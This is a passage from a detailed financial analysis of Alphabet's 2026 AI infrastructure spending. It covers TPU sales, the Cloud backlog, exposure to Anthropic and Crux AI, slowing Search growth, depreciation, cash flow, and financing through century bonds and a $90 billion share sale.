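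A sale produces revenue much sooner than a rental. Suppose a cloud company with revenue of $1 billion a quarter can either sell a system for $100 million or rent it out for five years at $8 million a quarter. Selling raises revenue by 10% in the quarter of delivery, but revenue then drops back unless the company sells another system. Renting raises revenue by only 0.8%, but the increase lasts five years and brings in $160 million in total.

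The rental brings in more money, but the cloud company has to house, power and maintain the machine, and it needs a new customer when the contract ends. With a sale, the buyer takes on those costs and the risk that the machine will stand idle.

Alphabet didn't say how much of Cloud's third-quarter revenue came from TPU systems. Cloud's revenue grew 103% from about $15.1 billion a year earlier, after growing 82% in the second quarter. Had growth stayed at 82%, revenue would have been roughly $27.5 billion, about $3 billion less than it was. If Alphabet sold more than $3 billion of TPU systems, those sales accounted for all of the acceleration, and the rest of Cloud grew more slowly than it had in the second quarter. Kurian said that growth was still very strong without TPU systems, which could be true whether or not the rest of Cloud slowed.

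In April, Ashkenazi expected the vast majority of revenue from the TPU agreements to arrive in 2027 and warned that it would vary from quarter to quarter with the timing of shipments. This will make Cloud's growth rate harder to interpret, because a large shipment could hide a slowdown in rentals and a late one could make a healthy quarter look bad.

TPU sales are also weak evidence that customers will use the capacity Alphabet plans to build. The budget excludes systems made for sale, and TPUs that a bank installs in its own building add no demand for Google's data centres. But Pichai said the sales give Google economies of scale, which should make the chips it keeps for itself cheaper.

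Kurian said that all of Alphabet's TPU inventory corresponded to signed contracts, according to 网易. If so, those chips were awaiting delivery, and the rise in Alphabet's inventory during 2026 was not a sign that it was making TPUs faster than customers wanted them.

### What the backlog covers

In October, Alphabet reported a backlog of $561 billion for Google Cloud on its earnings call and $567.7 billion for the whole company in its quarterly filing, which *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. At the end of 2025, the backlog was about $240 billion for Cloud and $242.8 billion for the company. Both figures grew about 2.3-fold in nine months.

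The table tracks only Cloud's backlog, with amounts in billions of dollars. The last column is an estimate based on the share of that backlog Alphabet expected to recognise as revenue within 24 months.

| Date | Cloud backlog | Share due within 24 months | Amount due within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 240 | Just over half | About 120 |
| End of March 2026 | 462 | Just over half | About 231 |
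| End of September 2026 | 561 | Just over 55% | About 309 |

Alphabet records revenue from rented computing gradually, as it provides the service, and most of the revenue from a TPU system around the time it ships. It needs machines for both, so during a shortage the backlog can grow because customers want more, because Alphabet is late in serving them, or both.

If Alphabet delivers the $309 billion on schedule, Cloud will earn an average of $38.6 billion a quarter from it for two years, 26% more than its entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cloud could therefore keep growing for a while without signing another customer. At the end of 2025, the same calculation gave about $15 billion a quarter, less than Cloud was already earning. This is the best evidence that Alphabet wasn't simply guessing at future demand when it raised its budget in July.

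Most of the increase came in the first quarter, when the backlog rose by $222 billion. It rose by $99 billion over the next two quarters combined. Ashkenazi attributed the first-quarter jump to demand for AI services and to the inclusion of TPU hardware sales, so the March figure includes a product that may have contributed little or nothing to December's. She said that most of the backlog still came from typical Google Cloud Platform contracts, but she did not say how much came from hardware.

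Cloud's revenue in the second and third quarters was $55.5 billion, some of it from the backlog and some from customers without long contracts. The value of new contracts in those six months was therefore probably between $99 billion and $155 billion, or roughly $50–77 billion a quarter. That is a large amount, but much less than the $222 billion or more that customers signed in the first quarter.

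### How much depends on Anthropic

A few enormous contracts probably account for most of the $222 billion added to the backlog in the first quarter. It would take 222 contracts of $1 billion each to add that much, and Pichai said Google had signed "multiple" contracts worth more than $1 billion that quarter, which suggests far fewer than 222.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for at least one of them. It agreed in 2025 to use up to a million TPUs. By October 2026, the filing for its planned share sale showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments linked to TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

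If all of that were in Google Cloud's backlog, Anthropic would account for about 71% of it. The true share could be much lower. Anthropic may owe some of the money to other companies that supply or host TPUs, and it may have signed some of the contracts after September. It may also be able to cancel some of its commitments, and Alphabet would leave those out of the backlog. Alphabet reports a single total for all customers, so Anthropic's share can't be determined from it.

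Cloud's current revenue appears to have a broader base than its backlog. Over the 12 months to April, 330 customers each processed more than a trillion tokens. The number of contracts worth between $100 million and $1 billion had doubled in a year, and Google was winning new customers twice as fast as a year earlier. Its customers included Bosch, Merck and American Express, which don't depend on selling AI. If Anthropic cut its orders, these companies would still need computing, but they probably couldn't use all the capacity Google had planned for Anthropic.

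Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so some of the demand is circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and gets its cash back, but it spends, say, $6 billion providing the service, so it has in effect paid $6 billion for shares in the start-up. That could be an excellent investment if the start-up succeeds, but if it fails, the shares will be worthless and the revenue will have made demand look stronger than it was.

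Circular funding matters less as more of the start-up's money comes from elsewhere. Anthropic sells its models to other companies and has other investors, so its payments to Google are not just Alphabet's own money coming back. But funding from other investors differs from customer revenue because investors can withhold it well before they have any evidence that people no longer want the product.

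Alphabet is exposed to Anthropic as both a supplier and an investor. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Cloud could lose a very large customer while Alphabet's stake lost value, which would also reduce Alphabet's reported profit. Anthropic would have to pay for most of a $400 billion commitment with revenue it hasn't earned or money it hasn't raised. The lack of a right to cancel the contract would do little to protect Alphabet if Anthropic couldn't pay.

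Parekh reports that by late October OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle would become the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them. This makes Google less dependent on Anthropic's success against its competitors, because OpenAI might need more TPUs if it took business from Anthropic. It gives Google much less protection against a fall in overall AI spending, which would hurt Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle.

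### Crux AI

Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a company that rents out TPUs. Crux launched in 2026 with $5 billion from the investment firm Blackstone, and Google holds a minority stake. The contract is only about 3% of Alphabet's total backlog, but it shows how a signed contract can still leave demand from end users uncertain.

Crux buys TPUs to rent to others rather than to use itself, so Alphabet may have a contract before anyone has agreed to use the machines. Alphabet can count Crux as a customer because it doesn't control the company. If Crux were a subsidiary, its purchases would cancel out in Alphabet's accounts.

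Crux aims to rent out 500 megawatts of TPUs in 2027 (data-centre companies often measure capacity by the power it draws). On 2 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of that, or about three-quarters, for five years. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, puts the lease at tens of billions of dollars. Meta was also close to a separate agreement with Google Cloud that could be worth tens of billions. The companies hadn't signed either agreement, and the terms could still change.

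Meta's lease would make Alphabet's contract with Crux much safer, because Meta has a large advertising business and could pay the rent even if its AI products disappointed. But adding the whole value of the lease to the $16.8 billion would count some of the same demand twice, because Crux would use Meta's rent to pay for machines it buys from Google. An agreement between Meta and Google Cloud, however, would be new business for Alphabet.

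Crux had recently asked banks to increase its loan from $22 billion to $29 billion so it could buy more chips, according to IT之家's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026). That suggests its orders from Google could grow. The larger loan would also leave Crux with almost six dollars of debt for every dollar Blackstone had put in, and Crux would need tenants who paid reliably for years.

### Why searches grew faster than Search revenue

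David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors wrote after the October results that Cloud had done what it was supposed to do. "The problem is everything else," he added, according to Gerut. Search was the most important of those other businesses. Its revenue growth was 17% at the end of 2025, then 19%, 17% and 12% in the first three quarters of 2026. It still brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as Cloud.

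Alphabet blamed slower Search growth on exchange rates, lower monetization of AI Mode, and changes in advertising spending in some industries. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, notes that growth had slowed for two quarters in a row.

Exchange rates made the slowdown in Search look worse than it was. Alphabet's total revenue grew 22% in the first quarter, or 19% excluding currency movements. If Search got the same three-point boost, its underlying growth was about 16%, not the reported 19%. The boost had gone by the third quarter, when Search grew 12%, so on that assumption its underlying growth slowed by about four points rather than seven.

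The quarterly filing gives a second way to break down the slowdown. Paid clicks, the number of times people clicked on adverts, rose 8% from a year earlier, and the average cost per click rose 4%. Together they give 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12, which matches the 12% growth in revenue. (The figures also cover clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store.)

Rijo reports that paid clicks rose 11% in the first nine months of 2026 and the cost per click again rose 4%. Clicks must therefore have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half before slowing to 8% in the third quarter. Exchange rates can't explain the slowdown, because they change how many dollars Google gets for a click in Germany or Japan but have no direct effect on how many people click.

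The cost per click rose by a steady 4%. Currency movements were pushing it up early in the year and probably down slightly in the third quarter, so prices in advertisers' own currencies seem to have been rising faster by then. It looks as though advertisers still wanted clicks and Google had fewer extra ones to sell, because advertisers who are losing interest in Google don't usually pay more per click.

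Alphabet mainly replied that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Pichai said this included commercial searches, which might lead to a purchase. Both claims can be true, because Google earns money from only some searches. On the April call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan said Google had historically shown adverts on about 20% of searches, and Schindler thought AI could raise that share.

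Revenue can grow more slowly than searches. Suppose a search engine handles 1,000 searches, shows adverts on 200 of them and earns an average of $1 from each of those 200. The next year, people make another 200 searches in a new AI mode, which shows adverts on 10 of them and also earns an average of $1 from each. Searches have grown 20%, but revenue has grown only 5%, from $200 to $210.

If the AI searches are all additional, that is a good result for the company, because revenue has still gone up. But suppose people also move 100 of their old searches to the AI mode. The search engine now shows adverts on 180 ordinary searches and 15 AI searches, so revenue falls to $195. The total number of searches still grows 20%, so we can't tell from fast growth in searches which of these is happening.

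AI can also change how people search. Someone planning a holiday might once have made one search and clicked on a hotel advert. In AI Mode, the same person might ask six questions and still book only one hotel. If the AI's answer is good enough, they may not click on anything until they are ready to buy. The remaining clicks might then be worth more to advertisers. That would fit the rising price per click, but one quarter's figures are not enough to establish it.

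In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, Forrester (2026) argues that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue, and that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown are temporary. Google thinks the AI Mode problem is temporary too. On the October call, Pichai compared it with the move to mobile phones more than a decade earlier, when Google worked first on making search good and then on earning money from it. Google was extending adverts to more AI answers, more countries and longer conversations.

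The comparison with phones is encouraging but limited, because a search on a phone still produced a page of links where Google could place adverts, while AI Mode needs new kinds of advert.

Google also sells adverts on other companies' websites and apps. In the third quarter it showed 14% fewer of these adverts than a year earlier. The website part of the business shrank while the app part grew. We would expect this if AI answers were sending fewer people to websites, but it could have other causes. The business is small compared with Search, with first-quarter revenue of $7 billion against $60.4 billion.

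Many of the Gemini app's users pay nothing. In April, Schindler said Google was focusing on the free version and subscriptions, and was in no hurry to add adverts. Alphabet had 350 million paid subscriptions by then, mainly from YouTube and Google One, which sells storage and AI plans. It said demand for the AI plans was helping revenue, but didn't say how many people were paying for AI.

### Proven, contracted and expected demand

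Customers have proved that they will pay for the computing capacity Google Cloud already had in 2026, at prices that give Alphabet a good operating margin. That mostly justifies the budgets of earlier years. But Google is renting machines from SpaceX, so a sudden surplus of capacity in the next few quarters seems unlikely.

Much of the demand for Cloud is under contract for 2027 and most of 2028. The contracts with ordinary businesses are probably the safest, and those with AI companies are riskier the more those companies rely on new investment. If a large AI customer failed, Alphabet could lose more than the contract, because it has also guaranteed some payments on other companies' data centres.

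In early December, OpenAI's planned purchases, Meta's two agreements, and any growth in Cloud beyond what the contracts cover were still only expected demand. That expectation is reasonable, given how quickly customers' use of computing has been growing, but Alphabet can't yet require anyone to buy the capacity.

The largest uncertainty is about the computing that Alphabet keeps for itself, a little under half of its AI capacity in 2026. People clearly use AI Mode and Gemini, but nobody has signed a contract to pay for the answers. The money would have to come from advertisers, through more clicks or higher prices, and growth in clicks was slowing in the third quarter. If click growth picks up as Google adds adverts to AI Mode, that would be much better evidence for this part of the budget than another record number of searches.

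## Whether the returns can cover the cost

Alphabet can lose money on computing even when customers pay good prices, if the machines become outdated before they earn back their cost. Most of that cost has not yet been deducted from profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion, but it recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, much of it for equipment bought in earlier years.

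### How capex reaches the profit figures

According to its latest annual report, *GOOG 10 K 2025*, Alphabet depreciates servers and network equipment generally over six years, and data-centre and office buildings over seven to 40 years. It does not depreciate land.

Ashkenazi told analysts in February that depreciation was raising both the cost of revenue, which includes running the data centres, and research and development spending. The cost of revenue therefore includes only part of the yearly depreciation charge.

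Depreciation in the third quarter was 49% higher than a year earlier, according to Rijo, compared with growth of 38% in 2025. It rose from 5.5% to 6.6% of revenue, which reduced Alphabet's operating margin by about one percentage point. At the Morgan Stanley conference in March, Ashkenazi had said the 2025 increase was "not a small number to offset".

### What $180 billion costs each year

The midpoint of the February budget was $180 billion. At Alphabet's 60/40 split, $108 billion would go on servers and $72 billion on data centres and networks. Spread over six years, the servers would add $18 billion a year to depreciation. The other assets would add $3.6 billion a year, assuming they last 20 years on average. The total of $21.6 billion is slightly more than all of Alphabet's 2025 depreciation, which was $21.1 billion, so one year's budget would roughly double the yearly charge, before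 counting whatever Alphabet buys in 2027.

The table repeats the sum with shorter lives for the servers. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Life of servers | Servers | Other assets | Total depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 18.0 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Four years | 27.0 | 3.6 | 30.6 |
| Three years | 36.0 | 3.6 | 39.6 |

Alphabet has assumed shorter useful lives for its servers before, three years until 2021 and four years until 2023. Going back to four years would add $9 billion a year to depreciation on the 2026 spending, or about 6% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating profit. Going back to three would add $18 billion, or about 11%.

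The example treats the whole budget as technical infrastructure, although some of it pays for offices and Waymo. It also assumes that all the assets enter service on the same day. The 20-year life is probably too long, because the $72 billion includes network equipment that lasts only six years. If network equipment made up a quarter of that amount, the total in the first row would be $23.7 billion instead of $21.6 billion. Any land in the $72 billion would lower the total, because land isn't depreciated.

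If Alphabet depreciates servers over six years, each dollar of capex adds about 12 cents a year to depreciation. The current plan of about $200 billion would add $24 billion a year. Assuming the same split throughout, Alphabet's capex from 2022 to 2026 would produce about $49 billion of depreciation a year once all of the equipment is in use. In the third quarter, depreciation was running at $33 billion a year. Equipment that Alphabet has bought or plans to buy by December would therefore raise annual depreciation by roughly $15 billion, even if it buys nothing afterwards.

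### How long an AI chip earns money

The best-known critic of the six-year assumption is Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 he wrote on X that the big technology companies were extending the assumed lives of their equipment even though Nvidia released new chips every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

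Alphabet lengthened the estimated useful life of its servers in January 2023, before most of its AI spending. The change reduced that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to five and a half years.

The reply to Burry is that old chips are still in heavy use. Google's Amin Vahdat said in autumn 2025 that the company had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said in November 2025 that the company had rented out some 2022-model chips again at 95% of the original price after a customer's contract ended. Both executives have an interest in arguing that chips last, but these are factual claims about their own machines and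 are probably true.

Vahdat's evidence is weaker than Intrator's, because a busy chip doesn't necessarily earn much. Suppose a company buys a server for $15,000 and spends $2,000 a year on power and upkeep. Customers pay $10,000 to rent it in the first year, but better chips keep coming out, so the rent falls by 30% a year. By the sixth year the rent no longer covers the running costs, so the company switches the server off. The table shows the profit the company reports, in thousands of dollars, if it assumes a six-year useful life.

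| Year | Rent | Running costs | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −2.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

This server is fully rented for five years, so a six-year life looks only slightly too long. But the company collects almost three-quarters of the server's cash in the first two years and reports losses on it from the fourth year. Over its life, the server earns $2,700 more than it cost, a return of about 9% a year. If the rent never fell, the server would bring in $8,000 a year after running costs and pay for itself in under two years.

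Much of Google's AI equipment is in its first two or three years, when a pattern like this makes profit look best, so there is reason to be careful with Cloud's rising margin. But Google's machines may not follow the pattern, because rents don't always fall. Amazon cut its standard prices for several kinds of Nvidia machine by up to 45% in June 2025, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving some of them in advance by about 15%.

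How long a chip stays worth running depends on demand as well as on newer chips. When computing is scarce, customers will pay for old machines. In 2026 Google was short enough of capacity to rent some from SpaceX at a higher cost than its own, which gave it good reason to keep its old TPUs running. In a glut, companies would probably idle the oldest machines first. A six-year useful life looks reasonable while the shortage lasts, but too long for AI servers if it ends soon.

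A copy of Alphabet's risk disclosures, *item1a risk factors*, lists technological advances among the reasons the company might change the useful lives of its assets. Alphabet also warns investors that an industry downturn could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". This warning is less confident than Ashkenazi's remarks about moving capacity to wherever the company needs it.

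If machines lost their value early, the loss might take time to appear in Alphabet's reported profit. At the end of its second year, the server in the example is worth $10,000 in the company's accounts, although it will bring in only about $4,700 more. If Alphabet tested that server alone, its accounting rules would require a write-down. But Alphabet tests groups of assets that produce cash together, so the profitable machines in a group can offset the weak ones. The test also ignores the time value of money. A group on the books at $100 million passes if Alphabet expects it to bring in $101 million over the next five years, even though that is a very poor return.

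### Where the cash went

Cash flow doesn't depend on estimates of useful life. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how Alphabet's free cash flow disappeared over four quarters. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
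| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Total | 179.6 | 159.8 | 19.7 |

Free cash flow for the year to September was $19.7 billion, down from $73.3 billion in calendar 2025. It fell because capital spending was $68 billion higher than in 2025, while operating cash flow was about $15 billion higher.

In the third quarter, operating cash flow fell by 13% from a year earlier even though operating profit rose by 30%. The main reason was *working capital*, the cash a company ties up between paying its bills and collecting from its customers. If Alphabet ships a TPU system in September and the customer pays in November, the sale counts towards third-quarter profit but the cash arrives in the fourth quarter.

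According to Rijo, changes of this kind used $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier they had added $3.8 billion, so the swing was $21.2 billion. Customers' unpaid bills absorbed $3.9 billion, tax payments $3.7 billion and inventory $3.2 billion. The largest item, at $7.8 billion, was "other assets", a catch-all category, so it's hard to tell whether that money will come back soon.

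Free cash flow in the quarter was minus $9.1 billion. It would have been about $8 billion without any change in working capital, or about $18 billion if capex had stayed at its year-earlier level of $24 billion, so it is misleading to blame the negative quarter on data centres alone. But capex is the more lasting problem. It accounts for about four-fifths of the $33.5 billion fall in free cash flow from a year earlier, and Alphabet plans to spend more in the next quarter.

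Analysts had expected some of this. 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives their average forecast for third-quarter free cash flow as minus $2.7 billion. With capex forecast at $55.1 billion, they must have expected about $52.4 billion of operating cash flow. Alphabet generated $10 billion less than that. It also spent less on capex than they expected, so weak operating cash flow accounts for all of the free cash flow shortfall that surprised them in October.

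Part of the shortfall may be temporary. Alphabet will recover its cash and make a profit when it delivers the TPU systems in its inventory and the customers pay. It put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. Without that spending, free cash flow over the period would have been about $6 billion instead of minus $5 billion. But a growing hardware business has to keep replacing the stock it sells, so Alphabet may not get much of this cash back while TPU sales are rising.

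A fine may also have contributed to the third quarter's negative free cash flow. Alphabet's third-quarter filing records a $5.2 billion payment of the European Union's fine over Android, according to Rijo. If Alphabet paid it between July and September, the payment accounts for more than half of the negative free cash flow and won't recur. But the filing also covers the first half of the year, so Alphabet may have paid the fine in an earlier quarter.

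### Why net income misled in 2026

Headlines usually report net income, the profit left after all costs and taxes. In 2026 it was a poor measure of whether the data centres were earning back their cost, because Alphabet's stakes in other companies changed it by tens of billions of dollars.

If a company owns 10% of a start-up worth $100 billion, and new investors buy shares at a price that values the start-up at $300 billion, the company's stake rises from $10 billion to $30 billion. The company reports a $20 billion gain, although it has sold nothing and received no cash. Alphabet accounts for most of its private stakes in roughly this way, adjusting their value when someone buys similar shares from the same company, so gains tend to arrive in large jumps. For publicly traded shares, Alphabet's reported profit reflects changes in the market price every quarter.

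Alphabet earned $9.11 a share in the second quarter of 2026, far more than analysts expected, while its operating profit was about what they had forecast, according to Kataria. Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026) lists about 12.2 billion shares in July, so net income must have been roughly $110 billion. Operating profit was only $40.8 billion, which means at least $70 billion came from outside the company's operations, almost certainly from gains on its investments. Free cash flow that quarter was minus $5.9 billion.

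Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the next quarter, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier, and Xinhua reports that net income fell by 24%. Lango linked the loss to SpaceX. The stake in Anthropic also lost value, according to *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026). Between the second and third quarters, net income fell by about 75% while operating profit hardly changed.

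Judged by net income, the budget would have looked very successful in July and like a failure in October. The gains on Alphabet's shares in other companies have some value, since it could sell some of those shares, but a higher price for SpaceX doesn't mean that Google's servers are earning more. Anthropic's value is more closely related to demand for those servers, which makes its effect on net income harder to interpret. When investors are optimistic about AI, the value of Alphabet's Anthropic stake and Google Cloud's sales are likely to rise together, and net income will overstate how well Alphabet's own data centres are doing.

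Operating profit avoids this problem, so it is the better measure of return, provided that one remembers how much depreciation is still to come.

### The profit that $180 billion would have to earn

Alphabet's executives said in July that they would keep investing heavily as long as projects met the company's return thresholds, according to Kataria, but they haven't published the thresholds. Suppose shareholders want 10% a year. Alphabet needs that return only on the money it hasn't yet recovered, and it recovers part of its investment each year as the machines earn. Spending $180 billion therefore doesn't have to bring in $18 billion of extra profit every year.

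The calculation works like one for a mortgage with a 10% interest rate and equal yearly payments. Paying off $108 billion of servers over six years takes $24.8 billion a year, and paying off $72 billion of other assets over 20 years takes $8.5 billion a year. The equipment must therefore bring in $33.3 billion a year after power, staff and other running costs. Subtracting $21.6 billion of yearly depreciation leaves $11.7 billion of extra operating profit a year.

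Shorter server lives change the cash requirement much more than the profit requirement, as the table shows in billions of dollars a year.

| Life of servers | Cash needed after running costs | Depreciation | Extra operating profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 33.3 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Four years | 42.5 | 30.6 | 11.9 |
| Three years | 51.9 | 39.6 | 12.3 |

If the servers last three years, Alphabet needs almost the same operating profit each year but has to collect over 50% more cash from customers and advertisers to earn it. The argument about how long chips last therefore matters, even though changing a useful life in the accounts doesn't change cash flow.

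A delay matters more for the profit target. If the equipment starts earning a year after Alphabet pays for it, the required profit with six-year servers rises from $11.7 billion to $15 billion. Taxes would raise it further. The estimate also assumes the equipment earns the same amount every year. If rents fall, as in the example of the $15,000 server, the equipment has to earn much more than the average in its early years.

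The revenue Alphabet needs to earn 10% on the new equipment depends on running costs. If those costs were a third of revenue, which is a guess, Alphabet would need about $50 billion a year in additional revenue. The operating margin on that revenue would be about 23%, well below Cloud's 36% in the third quarter. Cloud's margin could therefore fall a long way and the new equipment would still earn 10%.

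All of these amounts look achievable. Cloud's operating profit in the third quarter was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or $30 billion at a yearly rate. Most of that growth must have come from equipment Alphabet bought before 2026, when its budgets were much smaller. If the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025 produced even a quarter of the increase, that spending probably earned a return of more than 10%, though profit may not yet reflect all the depreciation on its newest machines.

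Alphabet's operating profit outside Cloud must have fallen by about $2.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, because Cloud's rose by $2.3 billion while the company's total fell slightly. A $1 billion charge for two European fines, which Rijo also reports, may explain some of the fall. One quarter doesn't prove that the computing used for Search and Gemini is earning too little. But that computing takes up a little under half of Alphabet's AI capacity, and unless it starts to add to profit, Cloud will have to earn the return on all of that capacity.

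The target also rises with each new budget. At the current midpoint of $200 billion for 2026, Alphabet needs $13 billion of extra operating profit a year, or nearly $17 billion with a year's delay. If it spends the $300 billion that some reports forecast for 2027, it will need another $19–25 billion a year. Together, the two budgets would require $32–42 billion a year more operating profit than Alphabet would have earned without them. That range runs from about what Cloud's growth added in the past year to as much as 40% more, and Alphabet would have to sustain the extra profit for as long as the servers last.

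## How the spending is paid for and who carries the risk

In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion. Over the same period, it raised roughly $142 billion by selling bonds and shares. It also signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment and guaranteed other companies' rent. Most of these commitments do not appear as debt in its accounts.

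### Borrowing for up to 100 years

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. The borrower usually pays a fixed rate of interest and repays the full amount on a set date. On 9 February, five days after announcing its budget, Alphabet sold $20 billion of bonds in its largest dollar sale ever, up from an expected $15 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending*, 2026). Sales in sterling and Swiss francs took the total to almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours. The sterling and Swiss franc sales were each the largest ever by a company in those markets (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI*, 2026).

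The sterling sale included £1 billion of bonds that Alphabet doesn't have to repay until 2126, with a coupon of 6.125%. Orders came to almost ten times that amount according to Particle.news' *Alphabet’s 100-Year Sterling Bond Draws Heavy Demand as AI Debt Risks Flash*, or more than seven times according to Longport's *Alphabet issued a century-long pound bond for the first time*. Both figures probably exaggerate the demand, because investors often order more of a popular bond than they want, expecting to receive only part of it.

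Most issuers of 100-year bonds are governments and universities. Before Alphabet, the last technology company to issue one was Motorola in 1997, according to *Google's borrowing binge* (Oreskovic, 2026). Insurers and pension funds were the main buyers of Alphabet's 100-year bond. They owe money to customers and pensioners decades from now, and the bond gives them a fixed income to pay it with.

Other investors had good reasons to stay away. Longport points out that Google is only about 28 years old and that the technology industry has changed enormously in that time. Few people would confidently predict what Alphabet will be doing in 2126, but the final repayment matters little to a buyer. At an interest rate of 6.125%, £1 billion due in 100 years is worth about £2.6 million now, and the first 30 years of interest make up 83% of the bond's value. A buyer mainly needs Alphabet to keep paying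 until the 2050s, which is still longer than Google has existed.

The bond's price can also fall sharply without a default. If investors start to demand a yield of 7.125% instead of 6.125%, a new ten-year bond loses about 7% of its value, while the 100-year bond loses 14%. The danger is greater for bonds sold when interest rates are very low, such as Austria's 2020 century bond, which has a coupon below 1%. A 100-year bond that pays 1% loses more than 60% of its value if investors start to demand 3%.

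Buyers of Alphabet's 100-year bond received little extra interest for taking these risks. City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* describes the rate as only marginally higher than on the British government's long-term debt. Some strategists saw the sale as a sign of the overconfidence that comes late in a boom. Richard Carter of the investment manager Quilter Cheviot agreed that the sale fitted the story of very heavy AI borrowing, but saw "very little sign of any indigestion" in the market for bonds from financially strong companies.

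### Six currencies and about $130 billion of debt

Alphabet sold bonds in three more currencies between April and June. The table uses the averages in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to the US securities regulator.

| Quarter | Currency | Amount | Average coupon | Average time to repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | US dollars | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Q1 | Sterling | £5.5 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
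| Q1 | Swiss francs | CHF 3.1 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |
| Q2 | Euros | €9.0 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Q2 | Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Q2 | Japanese yen | ¥576.5 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |

Alphabet borrowed in several currencies to avoid selling more dollar bonds than the market wanted, according to Euronews (2026). A company that sells too many bonds in one market has to offer a higher rate to find enough buyers. Swiss and Japanese rates are low, but Alphabet will have to repay more in dollars if the franc or the yen rises. It limits that risk by borrowing in currencies in which its foreign subsidiaries already hold assets.

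These sales raised about $52 billion. Alphabet's long-term debt was $98.2 billion at the end of June, more than double the $46.5 billion it had six months earlier. The company then issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, according to Rijo, so its debt was probably close to $130 billion by the end of September.

Alphabet can easily pay the interest. It came to $1.6 billion in the second quarter, or 4% of operating profit. That includes interest Alphabet added to the cost of unfinished buildings instead of deducting from profit. Alphabet also earned $1.4 billion of interest on its savings that quarter.

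### The four parts of the June share sale

On 1 June, Alphabet announced that it would also raise money by selling new shares. Reports give the total as $80 billion, $84.75 billion or $90 billion, and each figure was correct at a different date. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), a note by Alphabet's lawyers, explains how the sale grew. The table shows the amounts in billions of dollars.

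| | Announced | When Alphabet set the price | After the banks used their options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and preferred shares sold to the public | 30 | 34.75 | 40 |
| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradual sales on the market, at most | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 84.75 | 90 |

The banks managing the sale used their options to buy extra shares in full. The final figure of $90 billion includes up to $40 billion of gradual sales, which Alphabet hadn't started by the end of June. By then it had received about $49.6 billion from the other parts.

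Alphabet sold 58 million ordinary shares to the public for $20.5 billion after costs. Half were voting Class A shares at $355.20 each, and half were non-voting Class C shares at $351.80. After the October results, the shares closed at $283.82, about a fifth below what these buyers had paid.

The timing was good for Alphabet's existing shareholders. The company issued about 86 million ordinary shares in June, including Berkshire's, and would have had to issue about 107 million to raise the same money at the October price.

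Berkshire Hathaway bought 28 million shares for $10 billion in a private sale, split evenly between the two classes. It paid roughly the same price as the public, so it doesn't seem to have received a large discount for lending its name to the sale. At October's closing price, the shares were worth about $8 billion. This purchase is better evidence of Berkshire's confidence than the shares it bought on the stock market, because the money went to Alphabet, which said it would use it for general corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure. The purchase doesn't show that Berkshire had studied the returns on data centres more closely than other investors had.

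Alphabet raised $19 billion, after costs, by selling mandatory convertible preferred shares. These receive their dividends before ordinary shares do, and they turn into ordinary shares around 15 May 2029, whether or not the holder wants them to. Until then they pay 6.25% a year, compared with about 0.25% on an ordinary Alphabet share at the June price.

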